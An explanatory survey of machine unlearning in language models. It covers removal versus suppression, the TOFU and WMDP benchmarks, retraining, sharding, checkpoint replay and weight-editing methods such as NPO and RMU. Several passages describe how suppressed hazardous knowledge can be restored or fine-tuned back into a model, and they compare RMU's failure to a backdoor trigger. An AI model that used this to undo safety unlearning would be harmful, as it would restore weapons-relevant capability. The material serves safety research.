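# Machine unlearning with and without access to a model's weights

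## What unlearning is and who can do what to a model

Machine unlearning means making a trained AI model behave as if it had never learned certain data, facts or abilities. The idea grew out of privacy law, which in some places gives people the right to have their data erased. Researchers have since extended it to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. How much anyone can do depends on their access to the model. The company that trained it can retrain it or edit its weights, while a business that pays to send it questions can control only what goes in and what comes out.

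*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A chatbot trained on a large crawl of the web may answer questions about this person correctly, and the person may ask for those facts to be removed. Removing them is much harder than deleting a row from a database because of how a language model stores what it has learned.

### Tokens, weights and training

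A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 2 points above another's is about 7.4 times as likely. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

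The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which logits a model produces for a given text. Large models have billions of them, and training sets their values. The model predicts the next token of a training text, and the training program measures the error, called the "loss", which is high when the model gave the true token a low probability. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Pretraining repeats these steps over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

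Most people use the model through an API (application programming interface), a service on the developer's machines that accepts a prompt and returns an answer. They never handle the weights.

The weights contain no file on the private individual. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate a training example inside the weights and delete it. The training dataset does behave like a database, so a developer can find the article there and remove it, provided this happens before training.

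### Exact and approximate unlearning

One way to meet the request is therefore to delete the article from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Bogen and colleagues note that the field often calls this the "gold standard", a phrase they put in quotation marks.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) write D for the training data and F for the forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed. The retain set is D without F. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so the formal definition compares distributions of models rather than single models. Unlearning is exact if the resulting models follow the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the retain set. Approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions to stay below some tolerance.

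The person applying the definition chooses the distance. It may compare the weights themselves or the models' behaviour on a set of prompts. One popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes, that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again.

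Retraining a large model is often too expensive, so most of the research looks for cheaper methods. Retraining also protects the person in the example less than they might expect. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one individual's records but with the records of many similar people. This fully meets the definition of unlearning, but when a user supplies the individual's address and demographic details, the model generalises from the other people's records and reveals a true, sensitive fact about the individual's health.

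### Removal and suppression

Removal means taking information out of the weights, while suppression means stopping it from appearing in the output. Bogen and colleagues count two different activities as suppression. One is changing the weights so that the model tends to avoid a subject, which means that editing the weights does not necessarily remove anything from them. The other is leaving the model alone and changing the system around it, for instance by adding a filter that checks answers before the user sees them.

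Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify methods by what their designers intended. They class running the training procedure backwards on the forget set as removal-intended, and teaching the model to reply "I don't know" as suppression-intended. They also review growing evidence that many removal-intended methods work like suppression in practice.

Some of that evidence comes from image classifiers. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods meant to make a classifier forget a category of image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into more readable features, to find the features belonging to a category, then steered the network with them while it ran. For most of the methods, this restored the lost ability at a high rate. The information had stayed in the middle layers, and unlearning had changed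 only the final decision. Image classifiers are far simpler than chatbots, so the result may not carry over, but survey evidence on language models points the same way. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish changed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model. None of the method families they reviewed reached true forgetting.

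Researchers disagree about whether suppression should be called "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for retraining equivalence with a precisely specified forget set, and would call the rest alignment, editing or suppression. They object that papers claiming different things under one label are judged by the same scores, and that a model can score well just by not outputting the target information. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, instead define success as suppressing the target across many kinds of query while keeping other behaviour intact. They argue that a retrained model is usually unavailable for comparison, and that the comparison would not settle whether unlearning had succeeded anyway, because target information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact text is removed.

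When an individual wants a record deleted, the natural test is to compare the result with a model trained without that record. This test is a poor one for a developer who wants a chatbot to be useless to a bioweapons maker, because a model trained without certain textbooks could learn the same knowledge from others and still pass. "Unlearning" now commonly refers to both goals, so readers can't conclude much from a claim of unlearning until they know which one the method attempts.

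How useful suppression is depends on who might try to undo it. Ren and colleagues suggest that output-level suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, while Shankar and colleagues hold that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten. The disagreement is smaller when access is taken into account, because Shankar and colleagues are considering attackers who may have the weights, and an output filter does not stop those attackers.

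### Who holds what

Only the developer of a closed model holds its weights, so the developer has complete access to the model. Customers use the model through an API and have no access to its weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) see the developer's position as an advantage, because a company that keeps its model closed can unlearn hazardous knowledge before serving the model to anyone.

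An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who downloads it can change all the weights but usually has no copy of the original training data, so they can't retrain the model on the data left after removing the unwanted documents, or look up which documents mentioned the private individual.

| Access | Usual holder | What the holder has | Interventions it allows |
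|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Developer | Weights, training data and the means to retrain | Retraining without the forget set, and everything below |
| Weights-only | Downloader of an open-weight model | Weights and internal activity, without the original data | Fine-tuning or editing the weights with substitute data, and everything below |
| Logit | Customer whose API returns token scores | The score of every possible next token | Correcting the scores with a smaller model before picking a token, and everything below |
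| Text-only | Customer whose API returns only answers | Prompts in, finished answers out | Rewriting prompts, adding instructions, filtering answers, sending some questions elsewhere |

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CBD* that methods which edit the weights need access to the weights and their gradients (the directions in which training would move them), and that methods which correct token scores work only where the API exposes those scores. Neither kind of method works when the service returns only finished text. An API that gives scores for a few of the most likely tokens falls between the last two rows.

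Papers label these levels inconsistently, so it is safer to check what a party actually has access to than to rely on the label. Xie and colleagues use white-box, gray-box and API-only to describe the access of the party doing the unlearning. Shankar and colleagues use gray-box for an attacker who knows the model's architecture. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses "black box" for a setting in which the developer edits the weights and only the attacker lacks access to them. Li and colleagues assume that someone with API access receives logits as well as text, while Xie and colleagues' API user does not receive logits.

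Nothing a customer can do in the bottom two rows changes the developer's weights. Xie and colleagues say their own text-only method reduces exposure at the point of service but erases nothing, and works only if every query passes through the customer's screening layer. Maini and colleagues say unlearning by prompt gives no real privacy to someone exercising a right to be forgotten. If one company stops its customer-service bot from discussing the private individual, every other company using the same model still gets the old answers.

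Hosted fine-tuning falls between the weights-only and logit rows. Some developers fine-tune a model on their own machines using examples a customer uploads, then serve the altered model to that customer. The customer changes the weights without seeing them. This suits methods that need only pairs of questions and preferred answers, such as training the model to decline questions about a person. If the service accepts only example pairs, the customer cannot reverse the training objective, choose which layers to change or inspect the internal activity afterwards. The change also affects only that customer's version of the model. Li and colleagues mention hosted fine-tuning mainly as a danger, since a user can train hazardous knowledge back into a model that lacked it.

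### Records, concepts and capabilities

Requests also differ in what the model is supposed to lose. A training record is a specific item in the dataset, such as the Wikipedia article. A concept is a subject the model has learned from many records, such as the person, a fictional character or a series of novels. A capability is something the model can do, such as troubleshooting the culture of a virus.

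Only records fit the formal definition neatly, because a developer can list them and train a model without them. Concepts are harder to delimit. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King would mean forgetting the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with Spider-Man. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character it found in the data and still leave photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a lot that nobody wanted to lose.

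The usual way around this is to create records. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers turn a request about a person or a book into text samples on the subject and then unlearn those samples. This is practical, and someone who downloads a model without its training data has to do it. But the created samples were never part of the training data, so "the model trained without them" is the original model, and the formal comparison is meaningless.

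Another difficulty is that a model can keep a capability after forgetting the records that produced it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission and now has to undo it. Making the model fail on those particular problems is easy, but the solutions still influence the model if it uses the skill it learned from them to solve other hard problems. Whether the skill should be removed depends on whether a model trained without the solutions would have had it anyway.

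A customer of a closed model can usually name only a concept or a capability to unlearn, because they can't see the training data. The private individual may suspect that the developer trained on the Wikipedia article, but can't check whether it did or how many other pages repeated the same facts. The developer can search the data, but still has to find those pages before unlearning them. Maini and colleagues treat finding the forget set as a separate problem from unlearning it, and their benchmark provides the forget set.

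### TOFU and WMDP

That benchmark, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), is a controlled version of the private individual's request. The language model GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. In an early trial, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles often contained "shadows" or "tides", so the designers fixed attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors). Because the facts are invented, the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the experimenters can also produce the ideal result for comparison, a model fine-tuned on the retained authors alone.

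It comes with several scores. Answer overlap, or ROUGE, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Answer probability is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Model utility summarises what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores: overlap, probability and a third measure called the truth ratio, each taken on the retained authors, on real authors and on general world facts. A harmonic mean drops sharply when even one score is very low. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of about 0.81 but a harmonic mean of about 0.31.

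The truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct one. It is low when the model still favours the correct answer, even if it no longer outputs it. Maini and colleagues collect these ratios for the forgotten authors from the unlearned model and from a model trained without those authors, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets differ. The p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means the test does not detect a difference between the models. For scale, comparing a model trained on all the authors with one trained without a tenth of them gives a p-value of around 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

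Yoon and colleagues object that several later papers use TOFU without this comparison and count low overlap with the correct answer as success. That measure is misleading because the correct answers repeat much of the questions' wording, so even a model that was never trained on the invented authors scores well above zero. In the benchmark's own figures, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 for overlap before any fine-tuning and 0.98 after fine-tuning on those authors. A score near zero is therefore a sign of refusal or gibberish rather than of a model that was never trained on them.

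WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), published by Li and colleagues, tests for a capability using 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. An unlearning method aims to bring a model down to about that level without lowering its scores on general tests. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the designers asked about knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous material or leads up to it, and removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. They take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, since it may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

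WMDP has no list of training documents and no retrained model to compare with, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a test of capability suppression. Wrong answers to its multiple-choice questions are also hard to interpret. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a model may choose wrongly because the knowledge is gone, because the order of the options has changed, or because it can no longer write coherent text. A score well below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model needs some information about which answer is right to miss it more often than random guessing would.

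The two benchmarks also differ in how the model acquired the knowledge to be removed. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experiments that first teach a model something and then remove it, as TOFU does, from those that try to remove knowledge acquired in pretraining, as WMDP does. TOFU's facts come from one known source, a brief and recent round of fine-tuning, while the virology in WMDP comes from documents scattered across the whole training set. A method that works on TOFU's invented authors may therefore fail on virology.

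## Retraining without the data

Retraining from scratch is the standard for judging other unlearning methods because it doesn't require working out how the unwanted data changed the weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why working that out is hard. Training is incremental, so once a document has changed the weights, every later change depends partly on that one, and no efficient calculation can trace the document's effect through all those steps. The developer also can't return to the model as it was just before it was trained on the document, unless it saved a copy at that point.

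Retraining also gives the private individual evidence that the finished weights can't provide, namely the developer's record of how it trained the model. Because training involves chance, runs on different data can end with the same weights, so nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether a particular piece of data went into it.

All of this requires the original data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in their survey *Machine Unlearning* that retraining is impossible when the data is unavailable. Their example is federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the same problem.

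### What a full rerun costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. The training took about 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to running 100,000 of them for more than three months. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

The cost of the latest models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database. In July 2026, that run's cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. If costs had grown 3.5 times a year, it would have been more than 60 times the cost of GPT-4. The chart includes only models whose cost Epoch has estimated,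 so it may miss more expensive ones.

Retraining a model repeats only part of the work of developing it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, which wouldn't have to be repeated to remove a Wikipedia article. Retraining would still be very expensive for a single request. Because a run that leaves out 10,000 documents costs about the same as a run that leaves out one, a developer that retrains has good reason to handle requests in batches.

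Even a full rerun removes only the documents on the developer's list. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) studies requests to stop a model reproducing a song or a book when the requester doesn't know which documents, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token dataset contain it. Searching for similar wording or exact matches often produced forget sets that suppressed the text only weakly. A selection method that took the evaluation into account stopped nearly all reproduction of the text, but damaged the model's handling of other content. Those experiments concern the data given to an unlearning algorithm, but a full rerun would also train on any copy the search missed.

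### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), randomly splits the training data into equal parts called shards, with each record in only one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training. Every model answers each question, and the system combines the answers, in the simplest version by majority vote. To remove a record, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model. The other models can stay as they are because the record never influenced them, so the unlearning is still exact.

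With 20 equal shards, one deletion means retraining 5% of the system. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. Each random deletion has a 95% chance of missing a given shard, so a batch of 20 has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of missing it. On average, about 64% of the shards, or 13 of the 20, would therefore need retraining. For a batch of 60 the share is 95%, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. If the developer instead retrained one shard after each of 20 requests, the total work would be about the same as one full retraining.

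SISA also divides each shard into slices. The developer trains the shard's model on the first slice, saves a copy, adds the second slice, trains on both, saves another copy and repeats this for the remaining slices. If the unwanted record is in the 30th slice, retraining can start from the copy saved after the 29th. For a single random deletion, slicing makes retraining a shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average, because the later rounds use the most data and are the ones most often repeated. Slicing also takes a lot of storage, since 20 shards of 50 slices require 1,000 saved copies.

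Bourtoule and colleagues tested that arrangement on classifiers. On a dataset of shopping records, SISA processed 8 deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it processed 18 deletions 2.45 times as fast. Both classifiers lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy. But on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the correct category appeared among the classifier's top five predictions 19.45 percentage points less often.

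The speed-up is smaller partly because of the number of requests, since 39 random deletions reach about 86% of 20 shards. Accuracy fell because each model had too few pictures of each category to learn from. Starting every model from a base trained on public data nearly closed the accuracy gap in another image test, but SISA can't remove anything from that base.

### Why sharding suits language models badly

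Twenty classifiers can decide by majority vote whether a photograph shows a cat, but voting can't combine 20 different essays. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) adapts SISA to tasks other than classification, which required new ways of combining the models' outputs. To generate data, the experimenters pooled samples from all the models, but pooling would not help someone who wants one answer from a chatbot. A developer could instead average the models' next-token probabilities, but would then have to run all 20 models to produce each token.

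The models would probably also be worse. A language model learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems from the whole dataset, and under SISA each model would train on only a twentieth of it. The ImageNet result suggests this loss is large when the task is complex, and voting didn't make up for it.

Repeated information causes a further problem. If the private individual's details appear on 20 web pages scattered at random through the dataset, removing them all for this one request would mean retraining an average of 13 of the 20 models.

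### Replaying training from a checkpoint

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and repeats part of its training. During the original training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and of the internal state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. The training program also logs the examples it used at each step, the random seed and the size of the adjustments. To remove a record, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the record was first used and repeats the training from there, replacing the record with a blank that contributes nothing to the loss.

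On the same hardware and software, this gives bit-for-bit the same weights as a separate run from that checkpoint in which the record contributes nothing. The match depends on leaving the blank in place, because closing the gap would regroup the remaining examples and produce different weights, although that model would also be free of the record.

Abdullah X tested the method on Pythia 2.8B, an open-weight model with about 2.8 billion parameters. After the removal of a random 5% of the examples, every weight matched. The log took up only about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a checkpoint. The replay saved almost no time, however, taking 3,136 seconds when the original training had taken 3,183. With 1,013 deletions scattered at random, one was almost certain to fall near the beginning. If each example comes up once, m random deletions mean repeating about m/(m+1) of the training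 on average, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. Replay therefore loses its advantage much sooner than sharding does:

| Random deletions, handled together | Retrained with 20 shards | Replayed from an ideal checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

Replay works better when the unwanted records came late in training. In a smaller Pythia model, removing a group of late examples required repeating 41% of the steps. A developer who expects some data to be withdrawn could therefore schedule that data near the end of training.

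The developer has to set up the log and the checkpoints before training starts, so the method can't help with most existing models. Abdullah X's experiments removed examples from a short extra round of training on one chip, not from pretraining. Developers train large models on thousands of chips, and Abdullah X doesn't claim that replay would be exact in that setting.

In one experiment, Abdullah X fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's invented authors and then removed 400 of the 4,000 examples exactly. The truth ratios on those 400 barely changed. Abdullah X had not tested the model on these facts before fine-tuning, so it may have learned very little about them from the fine-tuning. A model can therefore score low on forgetting even when the data has been removed exactly.

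### Models with removable parts

Another approach trains the model so that each owner's data affects only one part of it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several smaller networks called experts and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Normally the experts train together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner takes a copy of a public model, trains one new expert on its own data while the public model stays fixed, and hands over only the expert and its entry in the router. The experts work together because each learned to work alongside the same public model. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry, with no retraining.

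The public model has 7 billion parameters, and training it on a trillion tokens took 512 H100 chips three days. Each expert then trained on a further 50 billion tokens. The combined model has 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active at a time. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

Keeping the data separate lowers performance somewhat. In a version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, though it used twice as much computing. When limited to the same computing as FlexOlmo, the ordinary model was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3.

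A newspaper could withdraw its whole archive from such a model immediately, but withdrawing one article would mean retraining the newspaper's expert. Neither step would remove anything from the public model, which would probably include the private individual's Wikipedia article.

Giving every article its own expert isn't practical, because the model would grow with each of millions of articles and the experts couldn't learn from one another's data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead lets articles share neurons. Each layer of the model has 500 neurons that are active for every article and 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article uses 100 of these sinks, determined by its title. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's sinks, where fewer other articles interfere with it. Facts that many articles repeat are stored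 in the neurons that are always active. To unlearn an article, the developer stops the model from using that article's combination of sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles so that they could switch off each article separately. When they switched one off, the model lost the facts that a model retrained without that article also lacked, but kept those that the retrained model could learn from other articles. Their model did about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks.

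This comes close to what the private individual asked for, but the design does not guarantee exact unlearning. Some information leaks into the shared neurons, and more leaks when the articles' sinks overlap more. Switching off a combination of sinks is also suppression, in the sense used earlier, because the facts stay in the weights. Someone who has the weights and knows how the system assigns sinks could switch those sinks back on. The developer could permanently set the article's sinks to zero, but each sink serves about 75,000 articles on average, so many such deletions could damage what the model stores about other articles. Requests also have to match the units chosen before training, and a request to remove a person mentioned in hundreds of articles does not.

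*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea of removable parts to capabilities. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge in existing mixture-of-experts models, including Gemma 4, into experts that can then be removed. This avoids training a new model from scratch, but REX edits the existing weights and does not reproduce the model that would have resulted from training without particular records.

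### Rerunning a hosted fine-tune

A customer of a closed model can unlearn data exactly only if the customer supplied that data through hosted fine-tuning. For example, if a business fine-tuned a model on its support conversations, including one with the private individual, it can delete the tuned model, remove that conversation from the training file and rerun the job from the original base model with the same settings. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) treats this kind of retraining as exact unlearning.

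Fine-tuning also takes little compute compared with pretraining. Abdullah X's fine-tuning run on the 4,000 TOFU examples took about 29 minutes on one chip, although the model was small.

The rerun has to start from the base model, because training the old tuned version further would keep the conversation's influence. The business also needs to delete the uploaded file and any other models it tuned on it. Before starting, it should check the provider's documentation to confirm that the same base model is still available for fine-tuning and that deleting a tuned model erases it. The rerun does not remove anything the base model learned about the individual from Wikipedia.

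Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects*, researchers sent a fine-tuned model 25,000 fixed prompts, removed from the training data every email address it reproduced, and fine-tuned the base model again. The new model reproduced addresses that the old one had not. Removing addresses at random could have the same effect. A business that reruns a fine-tuning job should therefore test the new model for other customers' details before using it.

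### Waiting for the next model

Developers of large models have a strong financial reason to wait until the next generation to remove data. They will pay for that training run anyway, so excluding the unwanted documents before pretraining adds only the cost of finding them. In effect, they handle all the requests that arrive during a model's lifetime as one batch. Retraining the old model becomes even less attractive as training costs grow.

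The delay is hardest on the person who made the request, because the old model can keep outputting the facts until the developer retires it. If its weights are public, copies may stay in use for much longer. The new model may also retain some of the facts. Developers sometimes use existing models to generate training text, and an old model that still contains information about the private individual could reproduce it in that text.

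## Editing the weights of a trained model

A developer that doesn't want to wait for its next model can change the weights of the current one, though none of the methods for doing this is exact. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do the same, because most of the methods need only the weights and a forget set, which the downloader can write.

Qiu and colleagues separate the choice of how to change the weights from the choice of which weights to change. The choices are independent, so a developer can apply almost any training objective to the whole model, a few layers or a small set of added weights.

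### Gradient ascent

Suppose the forget set contains a prompt x and an answer y, and the model gives that answer the probability p(y|x). The loss is −log p(y|x). Ordinary training changes the weights θ to reduce it, and gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction:

ordinary training: θ ← θ − η∇loss

gradient ascent: θ ← θ + η∇loss

The gradient, ∇loss, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and η sets the step size. Each step makes the answers in the forget set less probable.

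In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind gradient ascent: training lowered the loss on the examples to be forgotten, so raising it should roughly undo the training. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, and that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of back along the old one, leaving the model's internal representations largely intact.

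Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it shrinks as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the push but keeps its size. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.5, while one with a probability of one in a million gets a push of almost 1. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten, and the loss can rise without limit.

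Qiu and colleagues note that a large share of the tokens in a typical forget set have nothing to do with the target knowledge. In a sentence about where a private individual was born, only the name of the town is sensitive, but gradient ascent also makes "was born in" less likely.

When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B-chat, the model's utility soon fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a result they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality, which measures similarity to a model trained without those authors, rose briefly and then fell too. When they removed only 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. Stopping early can prevent the collapse, but the best time to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern. Using forget quality to find that time also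 requires a model retrained without the removed authors, which someone who downloaded the weights doesn't have.

A common variant, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises

−γ · loss(forget set) + α · loss(retain set),

where γ and α set the balance between the two.

Another option is to keep ordinary training but replace the correct answers with "I don't know". This loss can't fall below zero, so training has a natural end. The method also works through hosted fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tend to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

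### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy for the collapse. They adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. An unlearning request supplies only the rejected answer, so they removed the preferred one from the formula. The loss that remains, averaged over the forget set, is

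(2/β) · log(1 + r), with r = (p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))^β.

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, and β is a positive number chosen in advance. As the answer becomes less probable, r and the loss both approach zero, whereas gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound.

The gradient shows why training is steadier. Each NPO step has the same direction as a gradient-ascent step on that example, multiplied by a weight of 2r/(1 + r). At the start the two models are identical, so r is 1, the weight is 1 and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 0.1, it falls like this:

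| Factor by which the answer's probability has fallen | r | Weight on the push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 1 |
| e¹⁰ (about 22,000) | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| e²⁰ (about 485 million) | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| e⁵⁰ | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Each example has its own weight, so an answer that the model has already forgotten no longer dominates training while the model is still forgetting others. A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

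Zhang and colleagues also proved that the weights drift more slowly under NPO than under gradient ascent in a much simpler model, a logistic classifier with few, nearly unrelated examples to forget. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Doubling the length of training therefore doubles the distance under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO. A long enough run of NPO could still do damage.

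In experiments on TOFU, only NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05 when used to remove 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO combined with training on the retained authors reached that level while keeping most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retained authors, the combination worked even at 50% and 90%. The resulting models answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly, much as a model that had never encountered them might.

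NPO works less well on long answers because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 40 tokens drops from 0.90 to 0.55, the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of about e²⁰. NPO's push to lower that probability is then only a quarter as strong, although the model would still reproduce the answer word for word if it always picked the likeliest token. A variant called SimNPO divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens. It also uses a fixed margin instead of a comparison with the original model, so training doesn't require running a second model.

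### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both make specific answers less likely, so a developer has to supply those answers. A developer that wants a model to lose its knowledge of bioweapons can't list every dangerous answer, but can collect documents on the subject. For this case, Li and colleagues published representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. If the activations partway through the model are meaningless, the later layers receive no useful information.

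The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose a layer.
2. Pick a random direction u in the space of that layer's activations, and multiply it by a large number c.
3. Run forget text through the model and measure how far the layer's activations are from c·u.
4. Run retain text through both models and measure how far the new activations are from the original ones.
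5. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat.

If h is the edited model's activation at a token and h₀ the original model's, the loss averages these terms over the tokens:

‖h − c·u‖² on forget text + α · ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text.

The first term pushes the activations on all dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, while the second holds the activations on other text in place. The research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* calls the aim of the first term "scrambling" and stresses that the random direction stays constant throughout training. If the direction changed at every step, training would pull the activations towards the average of all the directions.

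Li and colleagues found that they only needed to update the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory. They took the forget text on biology from research papers and the forget text on cybersecurity from GitHub, where programmers share code. They used general Wikipedia articles as the retain text. They had also prepared harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity, but RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. They didn't try to remove chemical knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

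The training never used WMDP's questions, so a lower score means that the effect carried over from documents to questions. Scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, changed little:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
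| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Li and colleagues tried three other methods on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB removed the most biology knowledge of the three, but it lowered the model's biology score only to 43.8 and cut its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43 out of 10. After RMU, the conversation score was 7.10.

The direction doesn't have to be random. An early version of the method, called CUT, compared the activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" and pushed the model from expert towards novice. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. The edited models unlearned the WMDP material and also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The choice of direction can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to forgetting,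 so a developer should test for such changes.

Another problem with RMU, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), is that it disturbs all the features in a layer alike, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap there. The paper proposes a selective version. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that, as a consequence, a single word from the forget text can disrupt the model's answer to an otherwise ordinary question, much as a trigger word activates a planted backdoor. A medical student who uses a term from the virology papers might therefore get nonsense. As a remedy, the second paper adds random noise during training.

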